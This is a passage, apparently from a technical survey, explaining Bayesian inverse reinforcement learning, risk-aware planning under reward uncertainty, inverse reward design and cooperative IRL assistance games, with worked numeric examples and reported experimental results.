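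The likelihood comes from the Boltzmann model. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to collect reward, not exploring, and follows a policy that stays the same over time. The probability of a whole record of behaviour is then a product with one factor per action. In the form that later papers use, it is

P(D|R) = product over the observed pairs (s,a) of exp(β Q(s,a)) / (sum of exp(β Q(s,b)) over all available actions b)

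where Q is the action value under the best policy for R.

Suppose the plate owner is again equally likely to be careful or careless, but β is now 2. Two trips are one point better than the full stack for a careful owner and one point worse for a careless one, so a careful owner makes two trips with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 and a careless one with probability 0.12. After one evening with two trips, the probability that the owner is careful is 0.88, and after a second it is 0.88² / (0.88² + 0.12²) = 0.98. Each evening with two trips multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4, and each evening with the full stack divides them by the same number. The second evening counts as much as the first because the model treats actions as independent once the reward is fixed, so 98% is far too high if the owner made two trips both times because of the same sore wrist.

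The posterior over two candidates can be calculated by hand. A realistic problem has an unknown reward for every state, which makes the candidates impossible to list, so Ramachandran and Amir draw samples instead. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through the space of reward functions. At each step it proposes a neighbouring reward function and compares the posterior probabilities of the two. If the neighbour is more probable, the walk moves there. If it is only a third as probable, the walk moves there one time in three. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The comparison needs only the ratio of the two probabilities, so P(D) cancels and doesn't have to be calculated.

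Computing Q takes the most computation, because each proposed reward function is a new planning problem. PolicyWalk keeps the best policy for the current reward and repairs it only when a proposal makes some other action better. The repair usually takes a few steps. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior, the number of steps the walk needs grows roughly with the square of the number of states. In their proof, the largest allowed reward shrinks as the number of states grows. Only the product of β and Q affects behaviour, so shrinking the rewards with β fixed amounts to assuming a less and less reliable demonstrator, though they regard it as harmless.

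Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated demonstrator had stopped learning shortly before it reached the best policy, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Sampling from the posterior produced rewards closer to the true ones, and better policies, than Ng and Russell's method did. They also showed that, for a fully known optimal policy, Ng and Russell's method is equivalent to picking the single most probable reward under a prior that favours zeros. They recommended using the posterior mean instead, because a posterior often has several separate peaks and the highest can be a poor summary of the rest.

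### When the mean is enough

The mean has a stronger justification than being a fair summary. Suppose that the machine will learn nothing more about the reward and wants the highest expected value. For any fixed policy, the value is

V = (I − γP)⁻¹R

where P now holds the transition probabilities under that policy. The matrix in front of R depends on the policy and on the world, but not on the reward. The value from a given starting state is therefore c · R, where c lists the discounted number of visits to each state. Averaging over the posterior gives

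E[c · R] = c · E[R]

The right-hand side is the policy's value under the mean reward. The equality holds for every policy, so the policy with the highest expected value is the best policy for the mean reward. That policy also minimises expected *regret*, which is the best attainable value minus the value of the policy followed, c · R, because the best attainable value does not depend on the policy chosen.

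This proves Russell's point that a robot can plan with the average reward if it will get no further evidence about it. The posterior affects the plan only through its mean. The proof fails if the robot can learn about the reward as it acts and respond to what it learns, because the states it visits then depend on R and c is no longer a fixed list. It also fails if the robot does not maximise expected value.

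### One choice under four rules

Suppose a robot can take action A, which is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3, depending on what its owner wants. Action B is worth 3 either way. For a cost of 1, the robot can also ask the owner and get a perfect answer. It then takes A if A is worth 10 and B otherwise. The expected values are

- A: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4
- B: 3
- asking: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 − 1 = 6.9

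A robot that maximises expected value should ask, and should be willing to give up as much as 3.9 in reward for the answer. Asking is still worthwhile if the owner answers correctly only 80% of the time, because its expected value is then 5.14.

A cautious designer might not want to rely on averages. The *worst-case rule* compares actions by their lowest possible value. A less strict rule uses *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average over the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst tenth or half. The worst half for action A consists of the 0.3 probability of −10 and another 0.2 of +10, which gives an average of −2.

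| Rule | A | B | Ask first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 3 | 6.9 | Ask |
| CVaR, worst half | −2 | 3 | 4.8 | Ask |
| CVaR, worst tenth | −10 | 3 | 2 | B |
| Worst case | −10 | 3 | 2 | B |

If the robot can't ask, it chooses A under the mean and B under the other three rules, so doubt about the reward now changes the decision. The last two rows also show that extreme caution can make a robot less likely to ask. The owner might answer that A is bad, and the robot would then have lost 1 by asking and still end up with B.

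A related measure, *value at risk* (VaR), is the threshold below which the worst few percent of outcomes fall, rather than the average of those outcomes. It can miss a rare disaster. If A had a 4% chance of being worth −10, its 5% threshold would be +10, while its worst 5% of outcomes would still average −6.

Bajgar and colleagues ran a similar small example with a robot on a grid. The reward of every square was known except for one, which lay on a shortcut to the goal. The only demonstration was equally consistent with crossing that square and with avoiding it. Under the mean reward, the shortcut was worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so the robot took the shortcut. When the researchers subtracted two standard deviations from the reward to penalise uncertainty, the shortcut's value dropped to 2.7 and the robot took the detour.

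### Which question to ask

Asking a question is useful only if some answer would change what the robot does. If A were worth either 10 or 4, the robot would choose it in both cases, so asking would be a waste. Letting a person veto an action can also be useful, because a veto can change what the robot does.

In *active* IRL, the machine chooses its questions by calculating how much it expects to gain from each. A question is often a request for a demonstration from a particular starting point. The machine can choose the request it expects to provide the most information about the reward, but much of that information may be useless for deciding what to do. For example, learning whether the penalty for a broken plate is 20 or 20,000 greatly reduces uncertainty about the reward, but in the original kitchen the robot makes two trips in both cases.

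*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore chooses queries that reduce the value at risk of the regret. The algorithm samples rewards from the posterior, calculates how much the robot's current policy would lose under each, and looks for the query that would reduce the losses at the high end. It no longer needs to distinguish between rewards that lead to the same policy.

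### A written reward as evidence

Demonstrations are not the only evidence about what a designer wants. The designer may also have written a reward function, and Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat it as one more piece of evidence. Their assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. For a proxy reward and a set of true weights w, the likelihood is

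P(proxy | w, training world) ∝ exp(β w · φ)

where φ lists the feature totals that the robot would accumulate in the training world if it followed the proxy. β now measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.

The designer gave the robot a reward of 10 for a cleared table and no penalty for broken plates. Suppose that the written and intended penalties can each be only 0 or 20, that the two intended penalties are equally likely at first, and that β = 2. If the designer tested the robot with china plates, leaving out the penalty is evidence that the intended penalty is 0. For a designer who minds breakages, writing 0 leads the robot to carry the full stack, which is worth 7, while writing 20 leads it to make two trips, which are worth 8. This designer writes 0 with probability e¹⁴/(e¹⁴ + e¹⁶) = 0.12. A designer who doesn't mind breakages writes 0 with probability 0.88. The probability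 that the intended penalty is 20 therefore falls from 50% to 12%.

If all the tests used plastic plates, both written rewards would have led to the same behaviour. Either designer could have written either one, so the probability stays at 50%. The robot should trust the written reward about table clearing and remain undecided about china.

Making the probabilities add up to one is difficult because it requires comparing the proxy with every other reward the designer could have written, each with its own planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. In the first, they compared the proxy with a random sample of alternatives. In the second, they computed how the robot would behave in the training world under the proxy, treated this behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and ran maximum-entropy IRL on the imaginary demonstrations.

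They tested both in a grid world called Lavaland. The robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and never touch lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, which the designer had not thought of. The researchers measured how often the robot's route crossed lava in four versions of the task:

- The robot has a separate feature for lava, which is always zero in training.
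- The robot has two terrain sensors that always agree in training. On lava, one reads "target" and the other "grass".
- The robot receives 50 raw numbers for each square and no label for lava. The reward is a linear formula fitted to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains, with +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.
- The raw numbers first go through a classifier that knows only the three familiar terrains.

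A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava. Robots that combined the inferred posterior with cautious planning reliably avoided it in the first two versions and did about as well with raw numbers. All methods did much worse with the classifier, which sometimes misled the literal robot by labelling a lava square as the target. The cautious robots had a harder inference problem, because they had to infer both a reward and their uncertainty about it from terrain that was already classified. The experiment shows that the inference can identify what a robot should be unsure about, at least on small maps with linear rewards. It is weaker evidence about human designers, because the researchers chose the rewards themselves, at random in the first two versions and by hand in the others.

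### What caution costs

The posterior alone does not keep the robot off the lava. Training provided no information about lava, so the distribution over its reward weight is still the prior. If that prior is symmetric around zero, the mean weight is zero, and a robot that plans with the mean drives across lava as readily as one that takes the reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that planning with expected reward would ignore "the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". Their robot instead assumed the worst among a set of sampled rewards.

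A technical weakness of this rule is that adding a constant to the value of every option under one candidate reward can change the rule's choice, even though it doesn't change which option that reward favours. In the earlier choice, measuring values relative to A makes A worth 0, and B worth −7 if the owner likes A and +13 if not. The worst case for B is −7, so the worst-case rule now picks A, although nothing about the owner has changed. Choosing by the mean gives A both times.

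A designer therefore has to choose a reference point, and the choice affects behaviour. If the starting state always counts as zero, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. In Lavaland, comparing each route with the feature totals the robot would have collected in training gave the best results. The researchers suspect this worked because the test maps were so similar to the training maps.

The planner can choose one worst-case reward for the whole route or a separate one for each step. Suppose the robot knows that exactly one of two boxes is fragile. For a route that bumps into both, the step-by-step rule counts two breakages, though only one is possible. It was still more reliable in the experiment, because the planner had only a limited sample of rewards and the whole-route rule needs one of them to penalise every dangerous terrain at once.

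Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the worst of a finite sample is an estimate of value at risk. With 20 samples, the lowest value falls at about the fifth percentile on average. A disaster with a probability of 4% is missing from such a sample 44% of the time, so the term "worst case" overstates the protection this method provides.

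A bigger problem is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which a cautious robot would avoid just as it avoids lava. The robot has no evidence about either, so no risk level can make it avoid the lava but not the gold. The researchers expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the key to solving this problem.

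More evidence from the designer can help even without risk aversion. In a study that Hadfield-Menell reports, 30 people tuned rewards for five grid worlds. In one condition they wrote a single reward for all five, and in the other they wrote a separate reward for each. Software combined the separate rewards into a posterior and then averaged it. On 100 new random maps, the averaged reward led to significantly lower regret. Participants also finished faster when they wrote separate rewards, and rated the speed and ease of that method at 5.49 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.35 for the single reward. A second study with 60 people and a simulated robot arm had similar results. In both studies, participants saw the route they were supposed to produce, so the studies tested how well people can turn a known behaviour into numbers, which is easier than deciding what they want.

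### Bounding the regret

A designer may also want to know how good a policy is before letting a robot use it. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. If the possible regret is too high, the robot can request more demonstrations until the regret is acceptable.

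Brown and Niekum's method samples rewards from the posterior, calculates the policy's regret under each, sorts the results from lowest to highest, and takes a high percentile. With 1,000 samples, the simplest estimate of the 95th percentile is the 950th value. Taking the 961st value instead gives 95% confidence that sampling error hasn't made the estimate too low. Because multiplying a reward by ten also multiplies the regret by ten, the rewards need a common scale, so Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of each reward's weights to add up to one.

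They compared this with a bound on the absolute worst case. The worst possible reward puts all its weight on the one feature where the robot's totals differ most from the demonstrator's. The worst-case bound stays the same even if the demonstrations make that reward extremely unlikely. In a grid world and a driving simulator, the percentile bounds were tighter and more accurate. The percentile bounds also needed several orders of magnitude fewer demonstrations than earlier guarantees, since a formula like Abbeel and Ng's can require 19,000.

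The 95% confidence level accounts for sampling error, not for errors in the posterior. The bound can be far too low if people make systematic mistakes that the human model leaves out, or if the list of features is incomplete. The formula also treats the samples as independent, but successive steps of a random walk resemble each other, so the extra 11 places provide a smaller safety margin than they appear to.

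### Replacing demonstrations with rankings

Sampling was still far too slow for large problems. In an Atari video game, scoring one candidate reward means training a new player, which Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, put at more than ten hours on a graphics processor. Their method, Bayesian REX (short for reward extrapolation), avoids this by using a different kind of evidence. It takes a set of recorded games and a ranking that says which are better. The likelihood that someone prefers recording j to recording i is

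exp(β R(j)) / (exp(β R(i)) + exp(β R(j)))

where R(i) and R(j) are the total rewards of the two recordings under the candidate. Calculating these totals involves no planning, because the recordings already exist.

Before any sampling, a neural network learns to compress each game screen into 64 features. It trains on the rankings and on side tasks such as predicting the next screen or which action the player took. The network is then frozen, and the reward is a weighted sum of its features. The algorithm adds up each recording's features once, so evaluating a new candidate reward takes only a few multiplications. With 12 recordings and all 66 possible comparisons between them, a laptop produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

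Brown and colleagues then trained agents to play five games, using either the posterior's mean reward or its most probable reward. The agents had no access to the games' own scores.

| Game | Best demonstration | Player trained on mean reward | Player trained on most probable reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 |
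| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 |

Both versions beat the best demonstration in every game. This is possible because a ranking shows which changes are improvements, and the learned reward can favor further changes of the same kind. The mean did much better in Enduro and was never far behind in the other games. However, the rankings contained no mistakes because they came from the true scores.

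Another test evaluated a player that did nothing in Beam Rider. An idle player can survive in this game until the emulator times out after almost 100,000 steps, and the learned reward tended to give a little for every step. The idle player's mean predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four ordinary players, although its actual score was zero. Choosing by the mean alone would have favored the idle player. The flaw in the reward showed up in the fifth percentile of predicted return, which was −1,557 for the idle player and 31.5 for the best ordinary player.

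In Breakout, the same measure was misleading. One player that had learned from the most probable reward was excellent, with an average score of 401, but its fifth percentile was −370, the lowest of all. An idle player that never released the ball had a fifth percentile of 1.0, slightly above that of the weakest ordinary player. This probably happened because the rankings could not rule out that hitting the upper rows of bricks was bad. No demonstration had reached those rows or scored more than 32. The experiment showed the same problem as the pot of gold example.

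Two more rankings fixed both errors. The researchers added one game by each of these players, ranked the excellent player's game above all the demonstrations and the idle player's below them, and ran the sampling again. The excellent player's fifth percentile rose to 289, and the idle player's fell to −13.5. The rankings helped because they added information about the two cases where the posterior was most uncertain. A more cautious rule could not have fixed the errors, because the excellent player looked riskier than the idle one.

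Demonstrations are sometimes better evidence than rankings. On small grids, where both methods are practical, ordinary Bayesian IRL did significantly better than Bayesian REX when it had more than five optimal demonstrations, but Bayesian REX did better with flawed, ranked ones. Bayesian REX also leaves out some of the uncertainty about the reward because its 64 features are fixed before sampling starts. If those features miss something that matters, no sample can represent it.

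### From action values back to rewards

Q-based variational IRL, which Bajgar and colleagues published in August 2026, goes back to demonstrations as evidence. It avoids the repeated planning by reversing the direction of the calculation. Finding Q from R is a planning problem, but finding R from Q takes one line:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ × (expected value of the best Q in the next state)

For the robot that makes two trips, the first trip has an action value of 8 and the next state is worth 10, so the reward for the first trip is 8 − 0.8 × 10 = 0. Bajgar and three co-authors had already used this idea for sampling in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their sampler, ValueWalk, was faster than PolicyWalk and worked in continuous spaces, but sampling still became impractical as problems grew.

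The 2026 method replaces sampling with *variational inference*, which approximates the posterior with a distribution of a convenient shape. For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for Q, and a short list of numbers that determines how strongly different Q values are correlated. The correlations matter because raising every Q in one state by the same amount doesn't change the person's choices, so the demonstrations give more information about the differences between actions' Q values than about their absolute values.

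Training minimises

−(log-probability of the demonstrated actions) + (distance between the implied reward distribution and the prior)

The first term rewards the network for explaining the behaviour, and the second keeps its estimates uncertain where there is no evidence. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The network represents Q with normal distributions (bell curves). The maximum of several normally distributed quantities is not normally distributed, so the method approximates it with a formula from 1961. It also approximates the average of the Boltzmann probabilities.

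To check how these shortcuts affect the results, Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random grids of 64 squares, each with five demonstrations of at most five steps, and used 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the reference. A 90% interval should contain the true reward about 90% of the time. The new method's intervals contained it in 90.1% of cases and ValueWalk's in 88.8%. Intervals from AVRIL, an earlier variational method from 2021, contained it in only 52.1%, so AVRIL was badly overconfident.

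The researchers then compared policies optimised for the mean reward with policies that maximise CVaR over the worst tenth of the posterior. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100 under the true reward. The last two columns show averages over the reference posterior, which can exceed 100.

| Policy | Under the true reward | Average over the posterior | Worst tenth of the posterior |
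|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Q-based variational, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| Q-based variational, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

With accurate samples, caution lowers the average by 4.4 points and raises the worst tenth by 2.2. With the variational posterior, it lowers the average by 16.8 points and raises the worst tenth by only 0.7, which is less than the margin of error. The approximation is apparently good in the middle of the distribution and poorer at the extremes, where accuracy matters most for a cautious rule. Caution also penalizes the policy that is actually best, shown in the last row, which looks terrible in the worst tenth because it crosses squares the expert never visited.

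The posterior was more useful for choosing which demonstrations to request. On the grids, the method could choose starting points for up to 30 further demonstrations. It improved almost as fast as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, it started with one demonstration and chose among 100 possible starting points. It did substantially better than random choice, whether it chose points to gain information about the reward or to reduce the risk of regret.

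The method also works directly from screen images. With 20 demonstrations per game, it averaged 19.7 points in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong method that keeps only a point estimate, scored 20.0 and 740, and behaviour cloning scored 19.1 and 597. The new method assigned much more realistic probabilities to the expert's moves in games it had not seen. Bajgar and colleagues describe it as the first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels. Bayesian REX also started from game screens, but it learned from rankings and froze its image features before inference.

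The pixel results show that tracking uncertainty no longer requires a large sacrifice in performance, but not that it helps, because the researchers used neither cautious planning nor active questions in these games, and no reference posterior exists for problems of that size. The prior also took a lot of manual work, since the designers had to choose for each game how much weight to give shapes, motion and overall layout when judging whether two screens should have similar rewards.

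The designer also has to supply β. In the main experiments, the demonstrators were programs that chose actions with the Boltzmann formula, and the learner received the same β they used. When the researchers deliberately gave the learner the wrong value on small grids, underestimating the expert's reliability hurt performance less than overestimating it. With very few demonstrations, a value that was too low even worked better than the true one.

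## Goal inference as a joint task for person and machine, 2014 to 2020

Bayesian IRL, like earlier methods, assumes that the demonstrator would behave the same way if no robot were watching. People who know that a robot is learning from them often slow down, point at things or repeat a step. A robot whose model of people leaves this out will misinterpret some of their behaviour, and they will have no way to help it with the inference.

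Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used coffee as an example to explain two flaws of ordinary IRL. One is that a robot that watches someone every morning can correctly infer that the person wants coffee, but if it adopts the inferred reward function as its own, it tries to get coffee for itself. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell described a robot that washes its own face and then tries to drink the coffee, when it should have been making coffee while the person washed. Scoring the robot's actions by what they achieve for the person easily fixes this flaw.

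The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the demonstrator does the task efficiently. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach it, because the robot never sees where the spare coffee is or what to do when the pot has been on the hot plate too long. A person who wanted to teach would show these things, and the robot might ask what a button does or make an undrinkable first cup under supervision. Ordinary IRL does not account for this kind of teaching and learning. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that it doesn't let a person describe a goal in words either, because the robot would treat the speech as a demonstration of how to talk.

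### From hidden goals to a shared game

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) had already avoided the first flaw. In its *hidden-goal Markov decision process*, a person picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, from a finite list and then takes turns acting with an assistant. The assistant sees the state of the world and the person's actions, but not the goal. All rewards are measured from the person's point of view. The model also includes the person's policy, which depends on the goal and need not be optimal.

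Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best assistant is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable outcome, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. But their proof uses unusual cases in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. They also studied an easier version, in which the person is competent alone and accepts useful help, and unhelpful actions do no harm. In that version, an assistant that looks only one step ahead does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. The average difference, counted in missed chances to help, is at most the entropy of the goal distribution. Eight equally likely goals have an entropy of three bits, so the assistant misses at most three chances on average, however long the task is. The assistants substantially reduced the user's work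 in tests with people playing two computer games and in a third test on finding folders on a desktop computer.

The person in this model follows a fixed policy and therefore never decides to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player. Their model, *cooperative IRL*, is the simplest form of assistance game. It consists of

- a set of states s, and a set of actions for each player, a_H for the human and a_R for the robot
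- transition probabilities T(s′|s, a_H, a_R)
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, of which the true one, θ, is visible only to the person
- a shared reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)
- a prior P₀(s₀, θ) over the starting state and the reward parameters, which both players know
- a discount factor γ.

At each step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The person's policy π_H can depend on θ and on everything that has happened so far, while the robot's policy π_R can depend only on what has happened so far. The best pair of policies maximises the joint return:

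expected total of γᵗ R(sₜ, a_H,ₜ, a_R,ₜ; θ)

Since both players receive the same reward, the person benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, so the designer doesn't have to add a bonus for either. Researchers still use essentially this definition. *AssistanceZero* (2025), for example, also starts the game by drawing the reward parameters and the first state from a distribution chosen in advance.

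### Turning two players into one

Planning for two agents who know different things is usually extremely hard. The robot needs a belief about the person's goal, the person needs a belief about the robot's belief, and so on. Cooperative IRL avoids this regress because θ is the only private information.

Imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see but does not know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule with one action for every possible goal, such as "if you want soup, wait, and if you want salad, chop the spinach". The person looks up the right line and acts on it. The coordinator sees the action and updates the probabilities of the goals:

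b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, b, θ) × b(θ)

Here b is the belief before the action and b′ the belief after it. The game reduces to a partially observed decision problem for a single agent, the coordinator. Its hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that any pair of policies in the game has an equivalent in this problem. They also showed that the robot's belief summarizes everything relevant in the history, so some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state, that belief and, for the person, θ. Both players therefore plan around the belief as well as the state of the world. When the person chops spinach, for example, the action changes both the ingredients and the robot's belief about what they will cook.

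The reduced problem can still be large. With three possible actions and ten possible goals, the coordinator has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to choose from at every step. Researchers began to find faster methods in 2018. The reduction also assumes that the two players can agree on their policies before the game starts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this "clearly infeasible in reality", since nobody can program the person.

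Agreement matters because the robot can learn little from an action without knowing the policy behind it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot's updated belief depends on the person's entire policy as well as on the action the robot saw.

### Why a good teacher may act differently

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an example with office supplies to show that the best way to teach can differ from the best way to act alone. The person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

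A person acting alone makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. One of each is best only at exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this behaviour and sees two staples infers that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ is 0.5, so it makes 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples earn the person 1.02, and the robot's 90 staples then add 45.9, for a total of 46.92. One of each earns the person only 1, but the robot responds with 50 of each, for a total of 51. The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1 from the robot's better-informed choice.

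For any θ, making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The robot's responses remain optimal, so neither player can improve by changing policy alone. The example proves that expert demonstrations are not always the best ones. The average gain is small, from 69 to about 69.3 over all values of θ, because most people have a clear preference and would act the same way under either policy.

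Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested teaching in a larger problem, navigation on a grid. A simulated person first steered the robot from the middle of the map for half of the available steps. Then the robot started again from a random square and acted alone. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, with random weights between −1 and 1. Each feature was highest at a point given to both the person and the robot. The robot inferred the weights by maximum-entropy IRL.

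The researchers compared two demonstrators. The expert collected as much reward as possible during the demonstration. The teacher chose the route with the highest value of

(reward of the route) − η × (squared distance between the route's feature totals and the totals the robot would expect from someone with the true reward)

where η sets how much reward the teacher will give up to be informative. In one illustration, the map had two areas of high reward. The expert went straight to the better one and stayed, so the robot learned where the maximum was and little else. The teacher visited both.

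The researchers ran both demonstrators on 500 random rewards in each version. The teacher did better on all three measures, which were the robot's regret, the error in the inferred reward, and the difference between the behaviour implied by the inferred reward and by the true one (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 for each). These statistics show that the advantage was consistent but don't measure its size. In a follow-up test, the teacher did best when the robot expected a moderately reliable person. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If it expects perfect behaviour, many different rewards predict the same route, so the teacher can't show the robot which one is right.

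The experiment had no human participants, and one reviewer for NeurIPS, where the paper appeared, found it insufficient to show that the model is useful in practice. The simulated teacher knew which algorithm the robot was running and what behavior that algorithm would predict, which few human users would know.

### Pedagogic actions and pragmatic interpretation

An action is *pedagogic* when the person chooses it partly for what the robot will learn from it. The robot's interpretation is *pragmatic* when the robot takes into account that the person chooses actions this way. Similarly, a listener who hears "I ate some of the biscuits" assumes that the speaker did not eat all of them, because a speaker who had eaten them all would have said so.

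Suppose a person wants either soup, which needs tomatoes and bread, or salad, which needs tomatoes, bread and spinach. Both are equally likely at first, and the person starts with a random ingredient from the recipe. The person therefore starts with tomatoes half the time if they want soup and a third of the time if they want salad. A robot that sees the person chop tomatoes and takes this literally gives soup a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 60%.

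But someone who wants salad and wants the robot to know it would start with spinach, since only salad contains it. If such a person starts with spinach 90% of the time and with each of the other two ingredients 5% of the time, seeing tomatoes makes soup ten times as likely as salad. Because the pragmatic robot considers what the person could have done instead, it treats tomatoes as much better evidence than it otherwise would and gives soup a probability of 91%.

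Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, built this reasoning into cooperative IRL. Their human model is the Boltzmann formula with one change:

π_H(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

The action value Q now depends on the robot's belief b, so an action that corrects a false belief has a higher value and the person is more likely to take it. The formula includes a_R because the person is assumed to anticipate the robot's action. The robot uses the same formula for the likelihood when it updates its belief. Q and the robot's interpretation of the person's action therefore depend on each other, and Fisac and colleagues solve for both together at each step, working backwards from the end of the task.

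They tried this in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread, where only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. In one case, the person wanted soup, but the robot initially believed the goal was salad. On the second turn, the person waited. A literal robot failed to work out the recipe, but a pragmatic robot reasoned that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and switched to soup. The person acted the same way with both robots, so the entire improvement came from how the robot interpreted those actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that, in a similar kitchen, waiting makes no sense for someone cooking alone but is less likely to confuse the robot than picking up an ingredient.

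With four possible recipes, the pairs of players cooked the right one this often:

| Simulated person | Ordinary IRL | Pedagogic person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 (very unreliable) | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These results are for a simulated person who follows exactly the formula the robot assumes, but a real person may not be teaching at all. In the soup and salad example, someone who wants salad but picks ingredients at random starts with tomatoes or bread two times out of three, and the pragmatic robot then assigns 91% probability to the wrong recipe. The literal robot would assign it only 60%.

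Two players who both want to communicate can still fail if they use different codes. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a red button and a blue button used to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing red for the blue object works just as well if both players follow that convention. They expect people to usually choose the obvious pairing, but in many tasks no pairing is obvious. In a related setting, Hadfield-Menell showed that strategies in which the person's actions serve purely as messages can make learning as efficient as possible. These strategies can also do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the messages differently from how the person encoded them.

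### Learning the reward first, or while helping

In 2020 Rohin Shah and colleagues compared assistance with the more common two-stage design, in which one module learns the reward and a second acts on it. As Shah explained on the podcast TalkRL, the first module may ask questions and may pass on a probability distribution instead of a single guess, but learning ends once the second module takes over. Ordinary IRL fits this pattern, since the robot acts only after the demonstrations. In an assistance game, a single plan covers both learning and acting, which Shah said makes three kinds of behaviour possible.

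The first is to act while keeping options open. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, but she is at the office, so it can't yet ask whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make the crust, ask Alice when she gets home and then add the filling. Suppose the right pie is worth 10, each task takes one step, Alice gets home after the first step, and γ is 0.8. Starting with the crust is then worth 10 × 0.8² = 6.4. A two-stage robot that has to know the reward before it starts must wait for Alice, ask, make the crust and add the filling, for a value of 10 × 0.8³ = 5.1. If it guesses the filling instead, it finishes sooner but is right only a third of the time, for an expected value of 2.7.

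The robot can also limit its questions to what it needs to know. Both designs can include active questioning, but a module that only learns the reward has no basis for skipping questions about situations that will probably never arise. Shah imagined a household robot that asks when its owner likes to have dinner, what colour to paint the house, and where the owner would like to hide if Martians invaded. All three answers are part of the owner's reward function. A robot that plans its questions and actions together can put off the question about Mars until an invasion seems likely.

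The third benefit is that the robot can learn from what people physically do in the middle of a task. If it is loading the dishwasher and sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl straight away. A two-stage robot would have to watch someone make a whole pie before it could help with the next one. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) make the related point that designers often collect rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when people know least about what information the machine will need.

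According to Shah, alternating between the modules does not help. A robot that alternates ten steps of learning with ten steps of acting still has a learning module that doesn't account for the robot's plans and an acting module that can't plan to learn. Two-stage learning is equivalent to a special case of assistance in which all the communication comes before any action.

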